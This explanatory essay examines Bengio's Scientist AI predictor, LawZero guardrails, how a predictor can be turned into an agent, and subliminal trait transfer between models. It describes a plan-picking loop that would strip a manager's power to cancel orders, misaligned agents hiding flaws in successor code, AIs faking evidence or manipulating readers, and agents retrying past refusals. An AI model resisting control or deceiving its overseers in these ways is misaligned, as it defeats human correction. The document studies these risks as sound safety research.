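The 2026 paper measures danger in log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 1 per cent has −4.6, and one in a million has −13.8. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor; adding 0.69, for example, doubles them.

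Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of the harmful event *H* twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. The added risk is

Δ = log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld)

The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. For an agent's action, the comparison would be between taking the action and following some cautious default.

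Suppose the chance of a major power cut is 1 per cent if an agent leaves the grid's software alone and 2 per cent if it installs an update. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, so Δ is about 0.70. If another action raises the chance of a far worse disaster from one in a million to two in a million, Δ is 0.69. The first increase is 10,000 times larger in ordinary probability, but a threshold of 0.5 would block both actions. This sensitivity to small changes in probability is useful for catastrophes, which are unlikely at any one time but terrible. For lesser harms, it could block actions whose risk is negligible.

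The measure compares two futures, so danger that already exists does not count against an action. If the hospitals have a 30 per cent chance of running out of beds whatever the agent does, Δ is zero. Using the total risk instead would block almost every action during an emergency.

The log-odds of a zero probability are infinitely negative, so the design replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor itself. If the floor were one in 1,000, an action that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 2,000 would register as no change. The floor therefore has to be lower than any risk the designers care about. The predictor also has to be accurate at such low probabilities, which is hard to test because the events have rarely or never happened.

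### When safe steps add up to a dangerous whole

The guardrail checks one step at a time, so it can approve every step in a sequence that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose that α is 0.02 and that each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster that starts with a chance of one in a million. Every answer passes the check. If the effects accumulate, the risk grows like this:

| Answers released | Total added to log-odds | Chance of disaster |
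|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 500 | 5 | 148 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 per cent |
| 1,400 | 14 | 55 per cent |

If each of a thousand answers raises the odds of the disaster by only 1 per cent, together they multiply the odds by about 22,000. This is a bad case rather than a forecast, because most answers would have no effect on the disaster, some would make it less likely, and the effects of others would overlap. But the rule compares only individual answers with α, not their total effect, so it does nothing to prevent the bad case.

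The 2026 safety argument therefore requires designers to check or assume that no such build-up occurs. Otherwise, even a perfectly honest predictor behind a working guardrail might not be safe.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. If the budget were 1 and the scaffold was expected to release 1,000 answers, each could add at most 0.001, and the guardrail would withhold every answer in the table. But the predictor would then have to detect a change of 0.001 in the probability of a very rare event. If it underestimated each increase by 0.01, the system could exceed its budget tenfold without anyone noticing.

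A running budget would be more flexible, because the scaffold could use most of it on a few risky but valuable answers. Once the budget ran out, the scaffold would have to withhold any answer that carried a measurable risk. Resetting the budget every day would keep the system useful but let the total risk grow without limit.

Some steps are also dangerous only in combination. If an agent closes a city's clinics for cleaning, one after another, the first closures do little harm because patients can go elsewhere. If the guardrail's question includes the history of closures, its predictor can forecast that the last one would leave the city without a clinic, but by then most have already closed. The 2026 design makes this history optional. A guardrail for agents would need it, and would work even better if it checked the whole plan before the first closure.

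*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared current agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult predicted consequences, and agents whose actions the system restricted based on those predictions. Giving predictions more control over the agent did not reliably make it safer and more effective. Safety violations still occurred after individual actions whose predicted consequences the researchers had verified. The paper concludes that even reliable predictions do not help unless later decisions make proper use of them. A more honest predictor would not fix these failures, because they come from how the rest of the system uses the predictions.

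### Whether the predictor can keep up with the agent

Bengio and colleagues stated in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Although checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Rubik's Cube, the danger of an action is seldom visible in the action itself. A weak chess player who sees a grandmaster's move usually cannot tell where it will lead ten moves later, and a predictor that knows less than an agent about power grids could miss the danger in a change the agent proposes.

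*SafePred* (2026) provides some evidence for this condition. Its guardrail uses a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions on a computer. The researchers tested models of different sizes as the predictor, with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With high-capacity commercial models, the agent followed the safety rules more often and completed more tasks. The remaining failures came from limits in the guardrail's reasoning or from poorly written rules. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence about guarding the most capable agents of 2026.

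A weaker predictor could still be useful if it could identify where its predictions were unreliable and the scaffold blocked actions the predictor could not assess. The city would lose some of the agent's best proposals but avoid some of its worst. The log-odds rule does not block such actions automatically, so the scaffold would need a separate rule for uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the predictor's error and lower the threshold where that error is large.

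Keeping up with agents will be expensive. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the two governments had committed C$300 million, partly for computing power. The money allows research on a larger scale, but it does not guarantee a predictor as capable as the leading agents. Running a predictor as a guardrail could also be expensive, since one as large as the agent would have to make at least two estimates for every action.

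In the short term, Bengio's group proposes adapting existing language models to estimate risks and give brief explanations. This would quickly narrow the capability gap between the guardrail and the agent, because both could use the same kind of model. But these models have gone through the imitation and reward training that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, so the 2026 paper's argument for honesty does not cover this early guardrail.

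### What a refusal costs

The log-odds measure treats withholding as the safe choice. This is usually reasonable when the system only answers questions, but stopping an agent halfway can be dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new server and has already shut down the old one. If the guardrail blocks the next step, the doctors may have no records.

Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an action carries risk need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on. For the hospital, this might be restarting the old server. The fallback must be prepared before the agent begins and remain available at every stage. If the scaffold instead used the predictor to compare several fallbacks and chose the safest, the guardrail would itself be selecting actions for their consequences.

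An agent can also try again after a refusal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the computer and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and explains any refusal. After a refusal, the agent proposes a revised action. If the model approves none within a fixed number of attempts, the run ends and counts as a failure.

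The explanation can help the agent find an acceptable way to do the task, but each revision is another opportunity for error by the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly approves 5 per cent of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten harmful proposals is about 40 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but leaves more tasks unfinished.

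The results in *SafePred* show that older guardrails can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. On tasks with long-term risks, an unguarded agent followed the safety rules 93 per cent of the time and completed 23 per cent of its tasks. Adding a generic defence raised compliance to 100 per cent but cut completion to 2 per cent. An agent that does hardly anything breaks few rules, so compliance alone is a poor measure of a guardrail.

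A guardrail can make an agent both safer and more useful. On one set of tasks with immediate risks, a guardrail called HarmonyGuard raised compliance from 82 to 93 per cent and task completion from 21 to 38 per cent. On the tasks with long-term risks, it left compliance unchanged and reduced completion from 23 to 7 per cent. A good predictor should help most with long-term risks, and *SafePred* argues that predicting consequences makes a guardrail better at recognising them.

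False alarms matter even when a guardrail is accurate. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and the guardrail catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It will block about 100 harmless actions and nine or ten harmful ones. Because more than nine in ten of its interventions are false alarms, the operator has a reason to loosen the threshold or switch the guardrail off.

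### Agents that nobody guards

A guardrail reduces the risk only from agents that have it installed. Without guardrails, twenty agents that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe produce a total risk of 18.2 per cent. The table shows how the total risk changes with the share of these failures that guardrails stop and the number of agents they cover.

| Share of failures stopped | 20 agents covered | 18 covered | 10 covered |
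|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 9.5% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| 95 per cent | 1.0% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 per cent | 0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

When the guardrail covers only half the agents, improving it from 95 per cent to perfect lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point. Extending the 95 per cent guardrail to the other ten agents lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

The table probably understates the risk when only some agents have a guardrail, because it uses the same risk for every agent before guardrails are applied. People who refuse a guardrail may be careless, in a hurry or planning to do harm. If 18 agents have the 95 per cent guardrail and the other two each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 10.6 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent.

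Adoption is currently voluntary. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a tool that companies could attach to their existing models, and that it hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian developer Cohere. A company that installs the tool pays for it and accepts that it will block some tasks, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed by an accident. Companies therefore have too little reason to install it unless customers, insurers or governments demand it.

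Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and call for legislation and international treaties. A law could make large companies use guardrails, but it would be hard to enforce against someone running a downloaded model at home. The law would also have to cover internal tests, since OpenAI deliberately left out some safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

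Services that receive requests from agents could also extend coverage by checking those requests. A bank, a cloud service or a gym could do this without the consent of the agent's owner. It would see only the request and not the plan behind it, so it would miss some dangers that a guardrail attached to the agent could detect. But the request is enough to detect simple abuses, such as cancelling a stranger's booking.

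### Warning, forecasting and safety research

Predictors can also help defend against agents that have no guardrail, without the cooperation of the agents' owners. A hospital could ask one which weaknesses in its computers an attacker would probably use first, and a health ministry could ask which unusual cluster of illness most deserves investigation. Nobody has measured how much such warnings would help, but if they halved every agent's chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk with half the agents guarded would fall from 10 per cent to about 5.

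Developers could also use a predictor to test an agent before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI during an agent's training to assess its behaviour, create artificial situations to stress-test it and identify dangerous cases. This could find faults that are easier to correct in training than to block one action at a time. It would work best for companies that already want to find such faults and are willing to delay a release to fix them.

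A third use is in AI safety research, where the predictor could help researchers choose the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories. Suppose they think an agent's habit of cheating is equally likely to come from imitating people or from training on rewards. One experiment would reveal the habit 90 per cent of the time if the first theory is true and 10 per cent if the second is. Its result would provide 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. An experiment equally likely to reveal the habit under either theory would provide no information.

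LawZero likewise expects its system to speed up research by generating hypotheses and estimating their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think honesty is especially valuable in research on future AI. An agent with its own goals might propose code for its successor with a hidden flaw that serves those goals, and people might be unable to find the flaw. A predictor would have no such motive, although its mistakes could still mislead people.

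They want this research to answer, among other questions, whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. They suggest that such an agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system, because regulations and treaties cannot remove the danger entirely. If so, predictors would have to help people build a safer agent, as well as supervise agents and warn people about them.

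## How easily a predictor becomes part of an agent

Bengio and colleagues hope predictors will one day help people build a safe agent, but someone less careful could also build an agent out of a predictor. If that takes only a few lines of code, then "predictor-only" describes how people use a system rather than what the system is, and anyone with access can use it differently.

### A loop of three plans

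Suppose a shipping company wants a cargo of medicine ashore by Friday, but the cranes in its usual port have broken down. Its program queries the predictor for the probability that the cargo will be ashore by then under each of three plans. Waiting for repairs gets 20 per cent, hiring a floating crane 60 per cent, and diverting the ship to the next port 90 per cent. The program picks the plan with the highest probability and sends the captain new orders. On Tuesday a storm closes the next port. The program adds the closure to its queries and runs them again. Diverting now gets 10 per cent and the floating crane 55, so the program hires the crane.

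From outside, the system appears to have kept to a goal and found a way round an obstacle. The goal is in the words "ashore by Friday" and the instruction to pick the highest number. The memory is a text file to which the program adds each day's news. A line of code makes the choice by comparing three numbers, and the program can act because it has access to the company's e-mail. The predictor supplies only knowledge. If somebody had changed the goal to keeping the cargo at sea past Friday, the same predictor would have given 80, 40 and 10 per cent on the first day, and the program would have waited for repairs.

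Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could build an agent intentionally or inadvertently. They had a slightly different loop in mind, in which code repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answer. A company could build an agent inadvertently by automating its approvals. At first, a manager reads the three estimates and approves the top plan herself. After she has approved every top plan for six months, a colleague automates the approval to save time.

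Bengio and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 paper that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

The predictor only rates statements it is given, so something else has to supply the plans. A person or an ordinary language model can write them, or code can assemble them step by step. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion complete versions. If the code queries the predictor at each step for how likely the goal is under each option, and keeps the best option, it needs only 100 queries. This shortcut depends on good estimates for half-finished plans, and it will miss plans that look poor early but turn out well.

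A wide search also favours plans that the predictor misjudges. Suppose a thousand plans each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and the predictor's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will typically be about 82 per cent, so the program will give a high rating to a plan that is no better than the rest. The exact posterior would not have this fault, but every trained network only approximates it. The same search can turn up plans whose harm the predictor underestimates.

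### Whether the use makes the agent

A program that rates every legal chess move and prints the ratings is a classifier, but adding one line of code that plays the top-rated move makes it a chess player. Some critics of Scientist AI use examples like this to argue that the difference between agents and non-agents is too small to support much of a safety case.

Defenders reply that the rating program differs importantly from an agent because its answers depend only on what is likely. An agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, so when people change how they respond, it changes its outputs to get the outcome anyway. If the manager announced that she would always reject the top-rated plan, an honest predictor would still give the same three numbers for what would follow if the company carried out each plan.

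The reply is right about the predictor alone, but it is much less reassuring about the loop. Suppose one of the listed plans is to remove the manager's power to cancel the order and then divert the ship. Cancellation is one of the ways the plan could fail, so the predictor might accurately give this version a 92 per cent chance of success instead of 90, and the code would pick it. The system would resist control because the code always picks the highest number, even though the predictor has no drive to resist. A person writing down three plans would be unlikely to think of this one, but a program that generates thousands might produce it.

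### Predictors as a stock of planning ability

Some people who expect others to build agents anyway conclude that good predictors make the world more dangerous. They describe a planning overhang, in which planning ability builds up while agents are still weak, much as fast computers might accumulate before anyone writes a program that can exploit them. The first goal-seeking systems might otherwise have planned no better than an ordinary person with little influence, but if strong predictors already exist, these systems could query them for good plans from the first day.

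A predictor would also help a weak agent more than a skilled person. Suppose an early agent's own plans succeed 10 per cent of the time and an experienced manager's 50 per cent. A predictor that raises both to 60 per cent multiplies the agent's success rate by six and the manager's by only 1.2. People who hold this view therefore worry most about progress up to the human level, since people already have that ability and weak agents do not. One option they consider is speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on planners, so that agents arrive while planners are still too weak to help them much.

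The mechanism is plausible, but the recommendation to speed up agents is harder to defend. It assumes that predictors can get far ahead of agents, whereas programmers have been putting language models into loops for years, leaving little time for unused planning ability to build up. Scientist AI might create such a gap if it came to know much more than existing agents. But speeding up agents would bring forward the escapes that the argument is meant to limit, and nobody has measured whether having less unused planning ability around would justify that. The argument also leaves out what people could do with good predictors in the meantime, including building defences.

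### Parts that people can inspect

The opposite view is that agents are easy to take apart, and that this is good for safety. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, and the abilities to plan and to act. One person usually has all four, but people often divide them. A doctor interprets the tests and plans a treatment, while the patient decides what matters and takes the pills. AI developers could similarly divide the work between a written goal, a predictor and the code that connects them. An inspector could then read the goal, test the predictor against known outcomes and restrict what the code can access.

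Eric Drexler gave a broader version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, advanced AI consists of many services, each doing a bounded task such as designing a part or checking a design. People combine the services as needed to get general abilities without building one general agent. Drexler has also said that his model allows for dangerous superintelligent agents to emerge with relative ease, so he doesn't dispute that conversion may be easy. Unlike those who fear a planning overhang, he thinks the separate services give people something they can understand and manage.

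The log of the shipping company's program would show anyone inspecting it the plan to remove the manager's power to cancel, with 92 per cent beside it, before the order went out. In an agent trained on rewards, a preference for that plan would be spread across the network's internal settings. However, the log helps only if somebody reads it in time, and a builder who wants to hide the goal can keep the code private. The advantage would also disappear if builders trained a single network to do the work of both the predictor and the code.

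### What a loop adds by itself

Programmers have used such loops for several years. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) cites work from 2021 and 2022 in which code collects several complete answers from a model and selects one. It also cites a 2022 method that lets the model use tools and gives it the results. By 2023 researchers had added searches over partial answers and groups of models that work together. Recent papers often call the surrounding code a harness instead of a scaffold.

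Gai and colleagues also prove that code calling a model in a loop can solve a problem that the model cannot solve alone. For example, a model may only be able to determine whether a one-way street leads directly from one junction on a map to another. To find out whether a route exists between two junctions, the code starts at the first and uses the model to check which others it leads to directly. It adds these to a list and does the same for each in turn, until it reaches the destination or runs out of junctions. For a map of 1,000 junctions, this takes at most 999,000 checks. If a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation is true, no network of fixed depth can determine whether a route exists on maps of every size when given the whole map at once, even if it first generates a short chain of reasoning.

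Finding a route is a simple form of planning, so the result matters for safety tests. If an evaluator asks a predictor for a complete plan and gets a poor one, a loop built around the predictor might still plan well. However, the proof concerns every possible map as maps grow, and it does not show how large the advantage is on any practical task.

On small puzzles, Gai and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next symbol in correct solutions, then added a search procedure, which improved their results without any training on rewards. On competition mathematics, they used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 43.6 per cent of the problems when run in a loop that called it 85 times. A copy of the model trained on the loop's records and allowed a single attempt levelled off near 36 per cent, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way closed the gap. Builders can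 therefore move at least some of a loop's work from readable code into a network, if they are willing to use a larger one.

Scaffolds also make a large difference to much stronger models. *Harness-1* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into three document-search programs without further training. In a minimal loop, the model's final selection contained 51 per cent of the relevant material. A richer scaffold raised this to 81 per cent, and the richest to 85 per cent. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace in which switching among three scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 28 points. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed from one scaffold to another.

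The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results on software repair. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of tasks that each model completed across different scaffolds.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

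Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. The survey also found that complicated scaffolds did not reliably beat simple ones. The narrow range for the newest models fits the idea that stronger models depend less on the code around them, but it is only suggestive because these figures come from different teams using different sets of scaffolds.

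None of this shows how well a pure predictor would do in a loop. GPT-5.4 and the models in the table had gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which may have taught them to use a scaffold. The puzzle experiments avoid this problem, but their networks were tiny and their search procedures included a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles.

### What training on rewards adds

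A small model trained with reinforcement learning can outperform a much larger one that has only a scaffold. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a small model beat GPT-4o, run in several scaffolds, on 9 of 12 machine-learning tasks. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the small model had been trained on the same tasks, but the result still suggests that for some kinds of work a scaffold is a poor substitute for training on the task.

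*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) goes further and concludes that "post-training ate the harness". For models that already use tools well, elaborate search procedures and teams of workers often added nothing to a plain coding loop or made the results worse. Results from the DeepSeek V4 models hint at the reason. The preview versions did about equally well in two of the experiment's set-ups. The final versions, which had comparable base models but far more training as coding agents, did clearly better in one set-up than in the other. On this evidence, an agent's ability to use a plain loop well comes largely from its training, although the paper calls the comparison suggestive.

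Reward training partly teaches a model to work in a particular scaffold, so the resulting ability does not work equally well in others. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), one starting model improved after training in each of three scaffolds. But a different trained model, KAT-Coder, scored 3.4 points above its base model in the scaffold its developers report results for and 0.4 points below it in another.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) offers a rough comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On a set of tests in mathematics, science, writing and other subjects, the base models averaged 7.5 per cent when asked directly and 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. The instruction-tuned versions reached 51.1 per cent. The gain from the examples shows that base models can answer more questions than they do when asked directly, so better prompts may also close part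 of the remaining gap. However, these tests involve answering questions rather than pursuing a goal over many steps.

Scientist AI might work better in an agent loop than a base model of the same size. The code running the loop needs to know the chance that a plan will succeed. Scientist AI would return that number directly, while a base model produces likely text from which the code has to extract a decision. Scientist AI might also do worse, because it would have no practice in proposing plans or recovering from errors. Both possibilities are guesses until someone trains such a predictor.

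### Agents that call specialised predictors

An existing agent can use a predictor as is, by asking it a question and using the answer to pursue the agent's own goal. Even a very narrow predictor can be used this way. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited programs that predict the folded shapes of proteins as evidence that science can advance without agents. But when developers make such a program available, an agent may be able to use it as easily as a biologist can.

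How much a specialised predictor helps an agent depends on what was limiting the agent. Suppose an agent is looking for a better battery material. By itself it picks a suitable candidate 5 per cent of the time and gets a suitable candidate made correctly 20 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. If a predictor helped it pick a suitable candidate 50 per cent of the time, it would succeed in 10 per cent of attempts. Even with a perfect predictor, it could not succeed more than 20 per cent of the time, because the laboratory work would still fail four times in five. Specialised predictors are therefore most useful to agents that can already carry out the work but lack the expertise to choose what to try.

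### Barriers to conversion

Keeping no memory is the weakest of the proposed barriers against a user who wants to turn a predictor into an agent. The user can store the history in a file and paste it into the next question. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back to it would turn it into an agent. Keeping no memory may still hamper a hidden goal-seeker inside the predictor.

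Refusing requests for plans seems more promising. Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricted access and are optimistic that a public version would need only two rules. Users could ask only factual questions, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in their place. These rules block the loop that requests an agent's next action, but they don't clearly block the loop of three plans. Whether the cargo will be ashore by Friday if the company diverts the ship is a factual question in form, and it isn't about what anybody would choose. A stricter rule against all questions about the effects of actions would block this loop too, but it would also stop a health official from asking about the effects of closing schools.

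The guardrail catches some of what these rules miss. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent risk of harm from releasing that number, so the user gets no answer. Because the guardrail checks whether an answer is dangerous, not whether it would help a plan succeed, an agent with a harmful goal could still get answers to harmless-looking questions.

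A limit on queries affects large searches more than small loops. The shipping program sends three queries a day, no more than a careful manager might. Searching a map of a thousand junctions one street at a time could take nearly a million queries. A provider could therefore make wide searches slow or expensive, although users might spread their queries over many accounts. A provider could also look for suspicious patterns, such as a fixed goal with a changing list of plans, but people comparing their options ask questions in the same pattern.

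All these restrictions depend on keeping the weights private. Someone with a copy of the predictor can remove the filters, query it as often as their computers allow, and train the network further on rewards. That last step still takes skill. When *PostTrainBench* had AI agents attempt the further training of base models, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, brought the models' average score to 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official instruction-tuned versions. The result dates from March 2026, and later agents may do better. Keeping one predictor's weights private also doesn't prevent another group from training and releasing its own.

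Secrecy also doesn't stop a predictor's owner from turning it into an agent, and LawZero's founder, Bengio, intends to do so. In *Introducing LawZero*, he listed designing safe agents on top of such a predictor as one of his aims. In April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice. LawZero can write audited selection rules into its own scaffold, as its design requires, but it can't impose them on someone who builds a different scaffold.

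### The comparison that would settle the point

The existing measurements leave out the case that matters most, a large predictor with no instruction tuning or reward training that works in a loop on long tasks. Researchers could test this with a base model as a stand-in for Scientist AI. They would need three scores on the same tasks: *B* for the base model asked directly, *L* for the base model in a loop, and *T* for a reward-trained version of the same model in the same loop. The share of the trained agent's advantage that the loop provides by itself is then

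(*L* − *B*) / (*T* − *B*)

If the scores were 5, 35 and 65 per cent, the loop would account for half the advantage. The researchers would have to allow both versions the same number of calls and give the base model worked examples, since it does badly without them. They would also have to repeat the test in several scaffolds, because rankings can reverse between them, and include tasks where the first plan fails and the system has to find another.

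If the share were close to one, anyone who can query a strong predictor could also have a strong agent, so safety would depend on who has access and what they do with it. If it stayed close to zero even in the best scaffolds, making a capable agent would require further training, which a developer can prevent by keeping the weights private.

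## What happens to a predictor when the world it models contains agents

Keeping a predictor's weights private stops strangers from retraining it, but it doesn't keep their agents' output out of its training data. AI systems already write articles, computer code and training examples for other models, so a predictor trained on recent text will learn partly from them. Agents can also ask the predictor questions, so they can change its answers through both its training data and its prompts, without direct access to its weights.

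The effect of agents on a predictor depends on what it predicts. A text predictor, such as a base model, has to reproduce whatever agents write. A fact predictor, such as Scientist AI, can treat an agent's claim as evidence to explain, because its training data record who claimed what.

### Asking for a paper that an AI would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a powerful text predictor that has no goals of its own. The basic method is to give the model part of a document and let it predict the rest. A user who wanted progress on AI safety might supply the title page of an outstanding paper from a future year. To continue it well, the model has to infer who would have written such a paper, and the most likely author may be a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want.

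In an invented example, the model expects 1,000 papers on the subject, 100 by misaligned AIs and 900 by people. The title page implies a quality that 90 per cent of the AIs' papers reach but only 10 per cent of the people's. That leaves 90 papers of each kind, so the probability of a misaligned author has risen from 10 to 50 per cent. In general, if the starting probability is *p* and the requested quality is *k* times likelier from a misaligned AI, the new probability is

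*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10 per cent and *k* at 9, this is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50 per cent. A title page impressive enough to make *k* 81 would raise the result to 90 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess, where the players of an exceptionally strong game were probably exceptional people in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022.

They also saw a harmless version of the effect. A GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that its author was an AI writer. When they put the question of authorship at the start of the article instead, the model gave the author's name as "Sophia". This is only an anecdote, and they note that instruction training may have inclined the model to describe itself as an AI.

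A misaligned author would write to manipulate its readers, and the model would imitate that too. According to Hubinger and colleagues, neither the model nor any existing AI has to be superintelligent for this to happen. A human researcher who tried to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write would be a bad person to take advice from. But the researcher would have only human tricks to use, so the harm from one imitation would depend heavily on how capable the imitator was.

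### What the remedies cost

Users could describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The paper suggests a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, or even a nuclear war after which some surviving safety researchers keep working. However, the model may assign some probability to a superintelligence already existing and having faked the evidence. If that probability is one in 1,000, and the probability of the disaster followed by a brilliant human paper is only one in 10,000, the fake is ten times more likely. The model would then assign a probability of about 91 per cent to the hostile author that the user was trying to exclude.

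Developers could also train only on text from before powerful AI existed, or remove AI-written text from newer data. The first option leaves the model without recent knowledge. The second requires a nearly perfect filter, because a few missed documents would teach the model that some of the text it predicts comes from AIs. A hostile AI could bypass even a perfect filter by persuading people to write text that served its goals.

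Dividing the research into many short tasks makes each request less remarkable, but it gives the model more chances to imitate the wrong author. If each of 100 requests independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing this error, the chance of at least one error would be 63 per cent. The overall chance would stay at 1 per cent if every request depended on the same fact and the model already knew it, such as whether misaligned AIs exist. Users also couldn't feed the results of one task into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks even more like an AI's work.

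The most dependable remedy is to ask the predictor only for work that people could plausibly have done. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this limits its usefulness, because a predictor asked for something beyond any conceivable human society would almost certainly predict what an AI would write. They also point out that without a good remedy, predicting the future is dangerous if misaligned AIs are likely, so the method is fairly safe only when they are unlikely, which is when it is least needed.

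A fact predictor that worked as designed would avoid most of this. Users of a text predictor can specify only what could appear in its data, such as a human name on the title page, which an AI could also put there. Users of a fact predictor could specify that a person wrote the paper without help from AI, which would rule out an AI author however likely one was otherwise. They could also ask directly how likely a proposed safety method is to work. Recording text as claims makes these questions possible, provided that the predictor interprets factual statements as intended. The danger would return if someone turned the fact predictor back into a text predictor and had it write the paper.

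### Traits that pass through numbers

Text written by an AI can also affect a model that never has to imitate an AI author. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that demonstrated this. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they trained a student, a second copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

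The effect in that work depended on the teacher and student starting with the same internal settings. When they do, a small training step towards the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single pattern in the network's activity. The instruction to love an animal adds this pattern to the teacher's activity, and training on the numbers builds a similar pattern into the student. Removing the pattern from the teacher while it was generating numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same idea with different patterns, which would explain why transfer between them mostly fails.

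Subliminal learning can occur between models that don't share a starting point, although sharing one makes a great difference when the student is trained only on numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small base models, which makes its results especially relevant to predictors. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the two models differed in both their starting settings and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That rate is far higher than chance would produce, but the typical effect is tiny.

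Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small addition to a network instead of the full network. At its best setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without them, it did so in 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before training. The effect vanished when they trained the full network. Tang and colleagues did find it after full training, though in a much smaller model, so the dispute is partly about which models and settings the result holds for.

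Recording text as claims may not help here, and it could even introduce the problem. A language model is the obvious tool for converting billions of documents into records of who said what. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was still 18 points when the sentences were negative about dolphins, for example calling them vicious bullies. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and teacher and student were always the same model. Even so, a record that "someone wrote that dolphins are vicious" could be accurate and still carry the preference of the model that worded it.

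A rigid format, with fixed fields for the source, the date and the claim, would leave the rewriting model less choice of words, but that might not be enough. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. The random sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger models from another family.

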